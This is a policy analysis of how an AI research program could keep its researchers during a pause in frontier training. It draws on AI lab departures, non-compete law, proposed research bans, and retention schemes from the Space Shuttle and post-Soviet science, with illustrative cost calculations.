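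This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on idle AI researchers, but it doesn't show whether idleness made them more likely to leave. The eight departures came before the break, and none of these reports gives the number of people who accepted offers during it. The staff were also on holiday and knew when they would return. The episode does show that OpenAI's leaders thought even a week without work could give a rival an advantage. Colleagues who might talk someone out of leaving are harder to reach when the office is closed, and a recruiter can set a deadline that falls before it reopens.

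### The founders who left Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines Lab is a start-up led by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. In July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, but it still lost co-founders. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes the first departures. Andrew Tulloch joined Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another early member of the team. Thinking Machines said it had dismissed Zoph, but OpenAI gave a different account.

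Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. She said the role was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that she was rejoining OpenAI by 30 July 2026.

A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures had more to do with money than anything else. Kahn and Goldman suggest other reasons, including the start-up's limited computing power and, for a time, uncertainty about its products. Its shares were also harder to sell than those of an established company. A paused program could have the same weaknesses. It might own thousands of processors but be forbidden to use them for the experiments its staff cared about, and its managers could not say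 when it would next release a model.

The company continued without these founders. In June 2026 Murati was showing a new kind of model, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026). The moves were not necessarily permanent, either. Tulloch has reportedly left Meta too (*Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company*, The Free Press Journal), and OpenAI won back several people it had lost. Even if a paused program also won people back when it restarted, a rival would already have benefited from what they knew.

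### Could staff prevent a pause?

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the risk of losing staff could stop a company from pausing in the first place. It concerns a conditional pause, which a company has promised to begin if its models reach a stated level of danger. The argument runs as follows:

1. A pause would disrupt the work of the people who train frontier models. Many would have to change jobs within the company, and some would have nothing to do.
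2. These people have high status and long-standing connections, so they could persuade colleagues to join a protest. The letter of 2023 taught them that a threat to leave together can work.
3. Those who left could take their skills and inside knowledge to developers that had not paused, which would then advance faster.
4. A company that expected this would have a strong reason never to pause. If it did pause, it would lose people to companies that kept going.
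5. The departures would also bring more developers to the dangerous level of capability, where any of them might fail to stop.

The post recommends giving staff plenty of warning, perhaps with an internal betting market on the chance of a pause, and keeping an up-to-date plan for what everyone would do. It also suggests paid time off, for several years if necessary, and agreements between companies to pause together.

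One reader replied that software companies reorganize all the time. People who maintain servers or clean data can do the same work whatever the models are for, so fairly few researchers would need new projects. Another participant doubted that large parts of a company could change direction within days unless forced to, and proposed giving each employee a "pause role" in advance. Both points seem right, since the few people without work would include much of the core team.

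A more pessimistic reader objected that paying researchers not to work on capabilities would make talent scarce only for a while. Few people had experience with large training runs because few had access to the hardware, and high pay would attract tens of thousands of newcomers who could learn. AI systems might also replace some of the missing researchers. If this is correct, retention would protect the program's ability to restart but would not slow its rivals for long.

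The post assumes that most capability researchers would resent a pause, but it is written with almost no knowledge of how the laboratories govern themselves, as it acknowledges. Some researchers might instead leave if their employer refused to stop. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. Whether more researchers would resent a pause or leave over the lack of one probably depends on how convincing the evidence of danger is.

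The government could order a halt in a state-backed program, so a staff revolt would be less likely to prevent one than in a private company. The third step of the argument would still apply, because the government could not make researchers stay.

### Anthropic's promise to plan for a pause

One reply to the LessWrong post pointed out that Anthropic had already committed, in an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". The policy set out the safeguards Anthropic would need before training more dangerous models. During a pause, the company would work on security and whatever else safe training required, while customers kept their access to existing models.

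Continued sales would help pay the staff, an advantage that a government research program with no customers would not have. But the commitment, as quoted in the reply, did not specify how much money Anthropic would set aside, how long a pause it could afford or whether anyone's job was guaranteed.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Each researcher who joins a rival may shorten that lead. The training pauses companies made in 2026 were too short to show whether this happens.

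According to Wiblin, Anthropic later circulated a draft federal bill under which a government order to stop training would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin objects that this would make dangerous training too hard to stop. A 45-day order would make it easier to keep researchers, since most could wait that long before looking for another job. Repeated renewals would be harder on them, as Eisenhower's year-by-year extensions of the test moratorium were on the weapons laboratories.

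### How the outside option shrinks as more developers pause

Zeki's figures suggest that if one developer paused alone, most of the people who left would go to direct rivals and could resume their old work immediately. Others could raise money to start their own companies. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that researchers who leave DeepMind to start companies tend to bring friends with them. A start-up could therefore take a large part of a core team at once.

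If every developer in the United States had to stop, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta could no longer offer researchers large training runs there, but foreign employers still could. Zeki finds that the French company Mistral is gaining ground in Europe, as are ByteDance, Sakana AI and Sarvam AI in Asia. EFAI, the new European laboratory, would also be recruiting if it had opened by then. American companies might move researchers to their offices abroad unless the order covered those too.

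Moving abroad is harder than changing companies in San Francisco because it means a new visa, often a new language and sometimes a pay cut. Kahn and Goldman note that Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek do not compete for the same researchers as the American laboratories. Foreign staff who were already thinking of going home would find it easiest to leave.

Such a halt might gain little time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. If China also stopped but other countries did not, they thought the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Neither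 estimate appears to account for researchers moving to the country that was behind, which could help it catch up sooner.

Under an agreement that bound all the major developers, no employer could legally offer work on a large training run. Researchers could still adapt openly available models, which Tinker, the first product from Thinking Machines, helps people do. They could also build specialized systems, such as software for self-driving cars, or move to finance and ordinary technology companies. The Pragmatic Engineer lists Stripe, a payments company, and Databricks, a data company, among the firms that Anthropic and OpenAI recruit from, so those firms evidently employ people with similar skills.

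Ordinary technology jobs might be harder to get than usual. SignalFire found that hiring at large technology companies in 2026 was 25% below its 2019 level, although hiring of engineers was down only 11%. In a coordinated pause, researchers from several laboratories would also be looking for work at the same time.

Extending the earlier example of the engineer shows how much this could matter. Her $400,000 salary and the values she puts on the interim work and the restart are unchanged. The offers and moving costs in the table are invented.

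| Who pauses | Best outside offer | Cost of moving | She stays if she thinks the chance of a restart is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her program alone | $650,000 from a rival | $60,000 | at least 47% |
| Every developer in her country | $600,000 abroad | $110,000 | at least 13% |
| All major developers | $480,000 in finance | $60,000 | anything, even zero |

In the last case, her pay and the interim work are enough to keep her. But if the government used the weaker market to cut her pay to $300,000, she would again leave unless she thought the chance of a restart was at least 23%. A coordinated pause lowers the cost of retaining researchers but does not eliminate it.

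The pause might also last much longer. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last decades. A researcher who expects to retire before the restart has no reason to value it, however few rivals there are. During a halt that long, the program would have to train successors, as the weapons laboratories did.

### What employers can forbid

American courts do not force employees to stay in a job. At most, an employer can restrict where employees go next and what they take with them.

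The non-compete clauses proposed for MAGIC would have little force in California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and many of the relevant people, unless Congress overrode state law. California voids almost every contract that stops an employee from joining a competitor. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024 the law has explicitly applied wherever the employee signed the contract.

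British courts enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. British employers also use garden leave during an employee's notice period. Fortune (2025) mentions strict non-competes among the methods companies use to keep AI researchers.

Six months of garden leave might be worth more to a paused program than to one still advancing. If the nearest competitor is six months behind, it will have caught up with much of what a departing researcher knew by the time she can start there. The program must pay each departing researcher half a year's salary. Garden leave can also make recruitment harder, because a strong candidate may prefer an employer she could leave freely.

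Employees still owe secrecy duties to a former employer wherever they work, including in California. An employee may change jobs but may not take confidential code or documents, and her former employer can sue if she discloses trade secrets. Under the federal trade secrets law, a court may not block a new job merely because of what a person knows. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, and alleges that OpenAI used internal code names to get confidential information from job candidates. A court can examine copied files, but it is much harder to prove that someone avoided a failed method because she remembered trying it elsewhere.

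Security clearances add criminal penalties for revealing classified information, but they don't stop a researcher from resigning. They would also exclude many foreign scientists from the program, as they did at the weapons laboratories. Export controls could restrict moves abroad more directly. In October 2022 the US government required Americans to get a license before supporting the production of advanced chips in China. A similar rule could cover work for foreign AI developers, but not a move to an American rival. Export rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export, so broad controls could make it harder to employ many of the people the program wanted to keep.

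### Restricting the research itself

Unlike a non-compete clause, MIRI's proposal would forbid the work wherever a person did it. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, since better algorithms let developers get the same results with less computing power. A researcher could change employers freely but would gain little by moving if she wanted to continue the banned work.

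*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains why a limit on computing power alone might not be enough. About half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed less computing power than eight H100 processors provide. Without a ban on research, someone who left a paused program could legally continue this sort of work at a small start-up, and a limit on large training runs would only slow her down.

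Enforcing a research ban would require governments to watch people as well as computers. Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of relevant experts. Scher's catalog of 28 possible measures includes interviews with researchers, rewards for whistleblowers, monitoring software on work devices, secure workplaces without personal phones, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher acknowledges that some of these may turn out to be undesirable and that several are not ready to use.

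Breaking the ban could plausibly carry a prison sentence. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Much would depend on whether people expected governments to enforce the ban.

A research ban would considerably restrict personal liberty. A non-compete clause binds someone who accepted it in return for a job, usually for a limited time, but the ban would also bind academics who never worked for the program, potentially for decades. Scher warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers could serve an authoritarian state, but argue that letting a handful of people control a superintelligence would be a greater danger. Readers who think superintelligence is distant,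 or controllable by ordinary means, will find that argument much weaker.

Such a regime could also damage the program it was meant to protect. The proposed monitoring would be based on a person's expertise, so a young scientist who joined would have to accept that she might be monitored even after she left. Researchers who expected an agreement might leave the field or the country before it took effect. Interviews, protected whistleblowing and supervision of large computing centers seem easier to justify than lie detectors and stings, because they intrude less and leave people free to change jobs.

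### What a departing researcher is worth when AI does more of the research

When a researcher leaves, the program loses her labor, meaning the experiments she would have designed and the code she would have written. It may also lose knowledge, such as which methods work, which have failed and how to tell when a training run is going wrong. AI systems that do more of the research affect these two losses differently.

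Labor becomes easier to replace as AI systems do more of the work. If a program's AI systems can write and test most of its code, the program needs fewer engineers to restart, and a rival with similar systems gains less from hiring another engineer. Scher wrote in June 2026 that people were still important in AI research but that the balance would probably shift substantially within several years. Until then, most AI research needs both human experts and computing power, but in his view it would later need only computing power.

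Axios reports that some researchers expect their expertise to command a premium for only a limited time. This could make it harder to retain them during a pause in the near future. An engineer who believes automation will make her skills ordinary in two years has a strong reason to accept a rival's offer now, since both the offer and her old role may be gone when the program restarts.

A researcher's knowledge may stay valuable for longer than her labor. Scher observes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. A researcher could remember an important training method without taking any files. If her new employer had AI systems that could code the idea and test many versions of it, the employer could benefit within days instead of waiting for her to assemble a team. Automation would then make her knowledge more valuable even though it reduced the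 value of her labor, at least until the employer's systems could discover the same method themselves.

Automation could make the program less dependent on researchers' memories when it restarts. AI systems that carry out experiments can record each step and result in more detail than most people would, so less of the know-how would exist only in people's heads. But the program would have to preserve those records and be allowed to use the systems that could interpret them. If the pause also banned internal use of the most capable models, the program would again depend on the people who remembered how the work was done.

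## Whether guaranteed pay would keep them

A government can rarely forbid its researchers to resign, but it can pay them to stay. During a halt, it could guarantee everyone's salary, add a bonus for those who stay through it, or pay those who resign not to join a competitor for a while. These payments reward different behavior, and some payments made around the time of a halt encourage people to leave.

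### Four kinds of payment

| Payment | Who receives it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Severance pay | People whose jobs have ended | Leaving when the employer says so |
| Retention payment | People still on the staff at a stated date or event | Waiting until then |
| Pay guarantee | Everyone it covers, for as long as they stay during the pause | Remaining employed, even without the usual work |
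| Garden leave | People who have resigned but may not yet join a competitor | Keeping away from competitors |

In the stay-or-leave condition, severance pay lowers the cost of moving (c), as it did at the Super Collider. A pay guarantee makes pay during the halt (g) certain but doesn't raise it. A retention payment raises the value of staying, but only until the payment date. Garden leave delays when researchers can take the outside option (o).

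A guarantee also has to be believable. US agencies generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated, so an agency's promise of two years' pay would depend on the next budget. Congress could make the promise much stronger by appropriating the whole sum at the start or by placing it with an independent trustee.

### Completion bonuses at the end of the Space Shuttle

NASA planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010 and replace it with Constellation, a program of new rockets and capsules that would first carry astronauts in about 2015. Until the last Shuttle flight, NASA needed experienced people to keep a dangerous vehicle safe, but many of them knew their jobs would end soon afterward. NASA's *Shuttle Human Capital Plan* (2006) listed the loss of critical skills as one of the program's top risks. A year earlier, GAO had reported that NASA and its main Shuttle contractor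 expected trouble keeping skilled staff who could see no career beyond the Shuttle. GAO also doubted there would be money for retention bonuses.

Bonuses are a standard way to keep people in a program's last days, but NASA was looking for ways to keep Shuttle workers without relying mainly on bonuses, according to Aviation Week's *Alternatives to bonuses mulled to retain shuttle workers*. NASA's *Workforce Transition Strategy* (2008) relied chiefly on showing staff a clear path to challenging work on Constellation and other programs. Contractors' employees could work on several programs at once or retrain, and "in selected cases" they received bonuses. About 15,000 contractor employees and 1,700 civil servants then worked on the Shuttle.

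The contractors had the harder problem, because Congress had banned layoffs of NASA's civil servants in 2005. *New Workforce Orbit* (Testa, 2009) describes two payments offered by United Space Alliance, the main contractor for Shuttle operations. People with essential skills could earn a completion bonus by staying through the last mission. The company also offered enhanced severance to employees with at least four years' service, at one week's pay for each year of service, up to 26 weeks.

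Staff who stayed until the last flight could collect both payments, so they lost nothing by waiting for the company to dismiss them. Those who resigned early would presumably have received neither. Lockheed Martin, which built the Shuttle's external fuel tanks, also offered retention incentives to the people it needed for the last tank and flight.

NASA had its own power to pay retention bonuses to civil servants. The U.S. Code's section *Retention bonuses* allows one only if NASA has an essential need for the employee and the employee would probably leave without it. For positions that meet a critical need, the limit is 50% of annual basic pay. According to NASA's *Retention bonuses*, the agency could even use the money to stop someone from moving to another federal agency. In principle, the eligibility conditions keep bonuses from going to people who would have stayed anyway, but managers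 have to guess who is about to leave, and employees soon learn that an outside offer can earn them a bonus.

Enough people stayed to fly the remaining missions. *Fears of decline at NASA after shuttle* (2011) reports that cuts and attrition had reduced the Shuttle workforce from about 17,000 to 7,000 by the last flight. *NASA Plots Post-Shuttle Program, Eyes Job Cuts* (Eddy, 2011) gives a similar total of 5,500 contractor employees and 1,200 civil servants. The last Shuttle took off on 8 July 2011 and returned safely. United Space Alliance's *USA Announces End-of-Program Workforce Reduction* (2011) reports that the company planned to lay off 2,600 to 2,800 of its 5,600 employees in the following weeks.

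Opinions differed on whether the best people had stayed. Joseph Dyer, who chaired NASA's safety advisory panel, called the downsizing "well managed", though he conceded that any downsizing adds risk. Wheelon, a former aerospace executive and CIA official, complained in the same article, "You're left with the B students." Neither man gave figures on who had left. In a survey that NASA (2009) summarized, 70% of respondents said they would stay until the end, but the survey recorded only intentions, and people who planned to leave may have been less likely to answer.

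None of these accounts gives the size of the completion bonuses, how many people qualified or how many stayed to collect them, so we can't tell how much the bonuses achieved. The weak economy probably also helped keep people, since US unemployment was around 9% or higher for most of 2009 to 2011. The Shuttle shows that a program can lose more than half its staff and still keep enough to finish its work, if they know roughly when it will end.

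The completion bonuses did nothing to keep people after the last flight. NASA had also wanted to retain skills through the gap before Constellation, but in 2010 the Obama administration proposed cancelling it, and after the last flight no astronauts took off from American soil until 2020. The *2010 ASAP Annual Report* (2011) of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel listed workforce and safety culture among the panel's concerns. Dyer said the panel worried most about the lack of a clear and constant purpose among NASA, Congress and the administration, which made it more likely that essential knowledge would be missing later. A paused AI program would have to keep people through a similar gap, without a known end date on which to pay a bonus.

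### The Energy Department's payments to leave

When the Energy Department shrank its nuclear weapons complex after the Cold War, it offered contractor employees benefits for leaving rather than guaranteed pay for staying. According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1997), about 23,800 of them left with benefits in fiscal years 1993 to 1996. The benefits averaged about $25,600 per person and totaled $609 million.

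The department preferred volunteers, and nearly three-quarters of these people accepted early retirement or a payment to leave. Early retirement cost about $37,400 a person and usually added three years to the age and service that determined the pension. Other volunteers received about $20,100, and people the contractors dismissed received about $15,800. Over the same four years, total contractor employment at the sites fell from nearly 149,000 to about 110,000.

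Some early offers went to people the department still needed. At Fernald in Ohio, which had changed from weapons production to environmental cleanup, 255 people left in fiscal 1994. Within a year, the contractor had refilled all but 14 of their jobs with the same people or others who had similar skills. The department's inspector general found that nobody had required the contractor to identify the skills needed for cleanup. If Fernald's packages cost the national average, the department spent about $6 million to vacate jobs that the contractor then refilled. At Rocky Flats in Colorado, another contractor paid $800,000 to people who volunteered to leave and then hired replacements.

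The department later told its sites to plan more carefully. At Hanford in Washington state, for instance, employees with critical skills could not volunteer in 1995. Across all sites, contractors refilled only about 2% of the vacated jobs in fiscal 1995 and 1996. That rate is hard to compare with Fernald's 95%, because Fernald was a single site and nobody had collected comprehensive figures for the earlier years. The 2% also excludes people who came back through a subcontractor, whom the department did not usually track.

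Badly targeted offers therefore removed needed skills, at least at a few sites, but Fernald could replace those skills within a year. The workers or others like them were still available, and the contractor had plenty of notice that it needed them. If an AI program paid people to leave at the start of a pause, the ones it wanted back might already be working for a rival, so even a small mistake in choosing whom to pay could be permanent.

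### Small grants to Soviet scientists

The best evidence that money alone can keep researchers comes from a study of scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed. Government support for science almost disappeared after 1991, and some scientists went unpaid. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to support them through a new International Science Foundation. In 1993 the foundation gave more than 26,000 scientists $500 each, about a year's salary at the time.

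The foundation wanted to pay people quickly, so it automatically gave the money to applicants who met its conditions. They had to have published at least three papers in suitable journals between 1988 and 1993. They also had to declare that they intended to spend most of 1993 on their research, but the foundation could hardly check this.

The economist Ina Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, used this rule to separate the effect of the money from the ability of the people who received it. The method, called a regression discontinuity design, works as follows:

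1. Take each scientist's three most recent qualifying papers and note the year of the earliest. Someone with papers from 1988, 1992 and 1992 qualified, while someone with papers from 1987, 1992 and 1992 just missed.
2. Compare people on either side of the 1988 cutoff. They were otherwise very similar, so a sudden difference in their later careers probably came from the grant.
3. Divide that difference by the difference in the share who received a grant. Many eligible scientists did not apply, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of receiving one by only about 15 percentage points.

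Half of the scientists just below the cutoff were still publishing between 1998 and 2002. Ganguli estimated that receiving the grant raised this share by 40 percentage points. The grant also more than doubled the number of papers recipients published in the first four years. The effect lasted even though the grant was a single payment that most recipients must have spent long before 1998. It seems to have got them through the worst period, after which they could support themselves in other ways.

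The estimated 40-point effect on recipients is less precise than it sounds, because it corresponds to a jump of only about 6 points at the cutoff, and a small error in that jump would produce a large one in the estimate. The estimate also applies only to people with barely enough papers to qualify, who were probably not the country's leading scientists. Ganguli counted anyone who published at least one paper as having stayed in science, which would miss people who did unpublished research in industry. But Ganguli's published article of the same title (2017) also found that the grants significantly increased the number who stayed in science.

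The grant had a large effect outside Moscow, but in Moscow it did not measurably increase the share who stayed in science. Living costs were higher there, so $500 bought less. Moscow also had better-paid jobs outside science and more foreign organizations that might fund research. AI researchers have much better alternatives than anyone in Moscow had in 1993, so a year's extra pay might have little effect on them in a unilateral pause. In a coordinated pause, the best alternatives would be gone, so the effect might be considerably larger.

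The grant did seem to reduce emigration from Moscow. Among scientists there who kept publishing, recipients were 32 percentage points less likely to have moved abroad. But the leaders of the best research teams, who received another $1,000 to divide among their colleagues, became about 6 points more likely to emigrate. Ganguli suggests that the team money kept them productive enough to find jobs abroad later. An AI program that paid its researchers to keep publishing and improving their skills could also make it easier for them to leave.

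Soros meant the grants to be temporary. Other donors had not followed with permanent support by the time he began to reduce the foundation about three years later, as Gwynne reports in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation*.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay away from hostile states

Western governments had a more urgent reason to support some of these scientists. Thousands of people in the former Soviet Union knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and their salaries were collapsing. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 with American, European, Japanese and Russian backing, paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. Scientists proposed projects, and the sponsoring governments chose which to fund. The center paid participants directly for the time they worked, while they stayed employed at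 their own institutes.

This case is closer to an AI program's situation than Soros's grants were, because the sponsors most wanted to keep knowledge from a competitor. A weapons scientist who became a shopkeeper was a loss to Russian science, but he was not helping a hostile state build weapons.

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed Russian scientists with relevant knowledge about ten years after the collapse. One in five said they would consider working in a "rogue" state, meaning a hostile one seeking such weapons. Ball and Gerber still judged the Western assistance programs a success overall. A survey cannot fully establish that, because scientists who won Western grants may already have differed from those who didn't. Ball also worked at Livermore, which belonged to the Energy Department, the agency that ran some of the programs.

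A scientist who says in a survey that he would consider a job may never take it. He may not get an offer, or he may turn one down because his family would hate the move or because he thinks the police would stop him. Others may be willing but hide it from the interviewer. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons experts had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. On that account, the hostile states gained little from the people who left.

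Nobody knows exactly how many scientists emigrated from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 had gone to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. One former laboratory director, Igor Domaradskij, wrote in his memoirs that he was desperate for work in 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

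Paying people to stay in their home country does not necessarily keep their knowledge there. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that Russian institutions were increasingly training foreign specialists in weapons technology. In 1998 the Russian government closed a program for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg. An AI researcher could likewise stay on a paused program's payroll and still advise a start-up or talk too freely to friends at a competitor. Guaranteed pay would need to come with rules about outside work, which managers would have to enforce.

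The Russian programs had two advantages that an AI program would lack. Pay that was very low by Western standards was still a lot to the scientists, and many of them had moral objections to the alternative. Few AI researchers would have moral objections to moving from one well-known American company to another.

### What AI researchers earn

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic commonly advertised research engineer jobs with salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000, plus shares that could be worth more than the salary. A few people earned far more. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large. Pay has probably risen since.

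Governments pay much less. The ordinary US civil service scale stops just below $200,000, and other federal pay scales for scientists often have a similar limit. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, advertised technical jobs in 2025 at about £65,000 to £145,000. Both employers attract capable people who could earn more elsewhere, so some researchers accept lower pay for work they believe in. But these people chose government work, unlike the staff of a company that the state took over.

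A NASA-style bonus of 50% would raise a $200,000 salary to $300,000, which is still only at the lower end of salaries at the companies, before counting any shares.

### Why shares are a poor guarantee

AI companies give staff shares that vest, or become their property, in stages over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses their unvested shares, which normally gives staff a reason to stay. A pause could weaken that incentive just when the company most needs it. Investors value a frontier developer largely for what they expect its future models to earn, so they would probably value it less if it stopped training while its rivals continued.

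Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher receives $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares each year. The company announces a pause, and its value falls by 40%. Her shares are now worth $360,000 a year, so her total pay has fallen from $1 million to $760,000. A promise to protect her salary would not replace the missing $240,000. To restore her old pay, the company would have to give her 67% more shares, at the expense of its other shareholders.

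She may also find the remaining shares harder to sell. Employees of a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, and buyers may wait to see how the pause ends. If she received stock options instead, which let her buy shares later at a fixed price, a large enough fall in the share price could make the options worthless.

A pause would not always have this effect. If all the main developers stopped together, their valuations might all fall, making the shares in a rival's offer less attractive too. A company that expected a short pause could also grant new shares at the lower price, which would give staff a larger gain if the business recovered. But the appeal of those shares would depend on p, the staff's estimate of the chance of a restart, whereas guaranteed pay would hold its value even if staff became pessimistic.

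Another drawback of shares is that researchers who hold them lose money for every month of a pause, which gives them a reason to argue that the danger has passed.

### What a state program could offer instead

A state research program usually has no shares to offer. It therefore avoids the problem of a falling share price, but it would need other ways to compete with private companies that offer them.

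The simplest offer is a higher salary for the length of the pause. It keeps its value whatever happens to the program, and staff understand it. But it is also the easiest promise for politicians to attack, since the government would be paying people several times a minister's salary while their main work was forbidden.

The program could offer deferred payments, setting aside a fixed sum for each researcher and releasing it in stages to those who stay. These would work like vesting shares, except that their value is known in advance. An independent trustee should hold the money.

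In **a contractor-run laboratory**, such as Los Alamos or Livermore, a company or university employs the staff and can pay them outside civil service scales. US law caps the government's reimbursement for each contractor employee's pay at roughly $670,000 for 2025, though agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. A contractor may pay more from its own funds. This arrangement could match the salaries that frontier companies advertise, but not their largest share packages.

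Most of the people who lost their jobs after Apollo and at the Super Collider worked for contractors, so a program that hires researchers through contractors to offer higher pay would need to write job protection during the pause into the contract.

### What keeping 1,000 people might cost

The following example is illustrative. The attrition rates and the payment are assumptions, not estimates from any study.

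Suppose a program with 1,000 staff pauses for 18 months and hires no one. If a share *a* of the remaining staff leaves each year, the number left after *t* years is 1,000 × (1 − *a*)^*t*. At 15% a year, a rate between those implied by SignalFire's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, about 784 people remain at the end of the pause. At 40%, about 465 remain.

If a top-up of $500,000 a year for everyone reduced attrition from 40% to 15%, it would keep 319 more people over 18 months. It would cost at most $750,000 a person, or $750 million in total, which is about $2.35 million for each extra person kept. That is much more than the top-up because most of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway or who left despite it.

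The actual cost would be lower, because people who left would stop collecting payments. If they left at a steady rate, the program would spend about $666 million, or $2.1 million for each extra person kept. Paying the whole $750,000 at the end, and only to the 784 who remained, would lower the cost to $588 million, or about $1.8 million for each extra person. But a payment 18 months away is worth less to someone with a rival offer today, so it might not keep as many people.

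The estimate depends most on how far the money reduces attrition. If the rate fell only to 30%, about 586 people would remain, 121 more than without the guarantee, and each of those extra people would have cost up to $6.2 million to keep. Ganguli's result for Moscow is a reason to take this less favorable case seriously when rivals are hiring.

The program could save a great deal by paying only the people it could not replace. If its core team had 100 members, the same $500,000 top-up would cost at most $75 million. Or it could spend the original $750 million on that team, paying each member $5 million a year. But it would have to identify the core team correctly, and colleagues who received nothing might feel insulted and leave.

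Garden leave would be cheaper than any of these schemes, but it would not keep any of the staff. At 15% attrition, 216 people would leave. Six months' pay for all of them, at an annual salary of $400,000 each, would cost about $43 million.

### Why a small team can still break up

Average attrition is a poor guide to whether a small team stays intact. If each of ten people has a 15% chance of leaving within a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten remain is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%.

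| Yearly attrition | Staff remaining after 18 months, out of 1,000 | Chance that a ten-person team is intact after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 970 | 82% |
| 5% | 926 | 60% |
| 15% | 784 | 20% |
| 40% | 465 | under 1% |

The top-up in the example would therefore keep the skills of hundreds of staff, but any particular team of ten would still have a four-in-five chance of losing somebody. To have a 90% chance of keeping all ten for a year, the program would need attrition of about 1%, half the voluntary rate at Los Alamos in 1998.

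However, few teams need every member. If any eight of the ten could restart the work, the team would have an 82% chance of still being able to do so after a year at 15% attrition. Training people before a pause to cover for one another could therefore protect a team better than a large raise. It would also cost less, though it would take time from research.

People in the same team do not really decide independently whether to leave. If they tend to leave together, the team's chance of staying whole is higher than these figures, but when people do leave, the team may lose half its members at once.

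### What pay cannot replace

NASA's civil servants had guaranteed jobs at the end of the Shuttle program, but they still worried. Michael Kincaid, a personnel manager at Johnson Space Center, told Testa, "Civil servants have jobs, so the question is, 'What will I be doing?'" In a survey, staff said they feared losing their team, especially the contractors they worked beside. Some worried that colleagues would take all the good jobs first or that they would lack the skills for the new program. NASA responded with training, regular meetings and grief counseling.

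Researchers in a paused AI program would have the same worries, and money would not settle most of them. Researchers want to see whether their ideas work, and many want credit for the results. Their skills may also go out of date during a long pause, leaving them with fewer options elsewhere. An ambitious researcher who expects this has a reason to leave early, even if the program matches a rival's pay.

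Extra pay also means less to people who are already rich. A researcher with $20 million in shares from an earlier employer may hardly notice another $500,000 a year, and she is likely to be among the most experienced staff. The extra pay would matter more to younger colleagues with mortgages.

Guaranteed pay is the better option when uncertain income is the main problem, as it was for many scientists in 1993. It can also help people who want to stay but have families to support.

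### Paying people to prolong a pause

A top-up that lasts as long as the pause gives staff a reason to prolong the pause. At $500,000 a year, each additional month is worth about $42,000 to every employee. Most of them have no power over when work resumes, but some would run the evaluations that determine whether the program has met its conditions for restarting. They could cause a delay without cheating, by asking for one more test or hesitating over an ambiguous result, and either might be reasonable.

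If the program paid a large bonus on the day training resumed, staff would earn more by finding that the models were safe. That seems worse than an incentive to prolong the halt, because a mistaken restart could do more harm than an unnecessary month of waiting. The bonus would also reward people only for staying until the restart, which is when the program would need them most. United Space Alliance could end its completion bonuses with the last Shuttle flight because it had no further work for many of the people who earned them.

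Paying on fixed dates would avoid much of this. The program could pay everyone still on its staff $250,000 after six, 12 and 18 months, whether or not the pause had ended. Those who stayed would receive the same total whenever training resumed within the 18 months. If it resumed after six months, the government would pay more than it needed to for the pause, but the remaining payments would help keep the team together through the restart.

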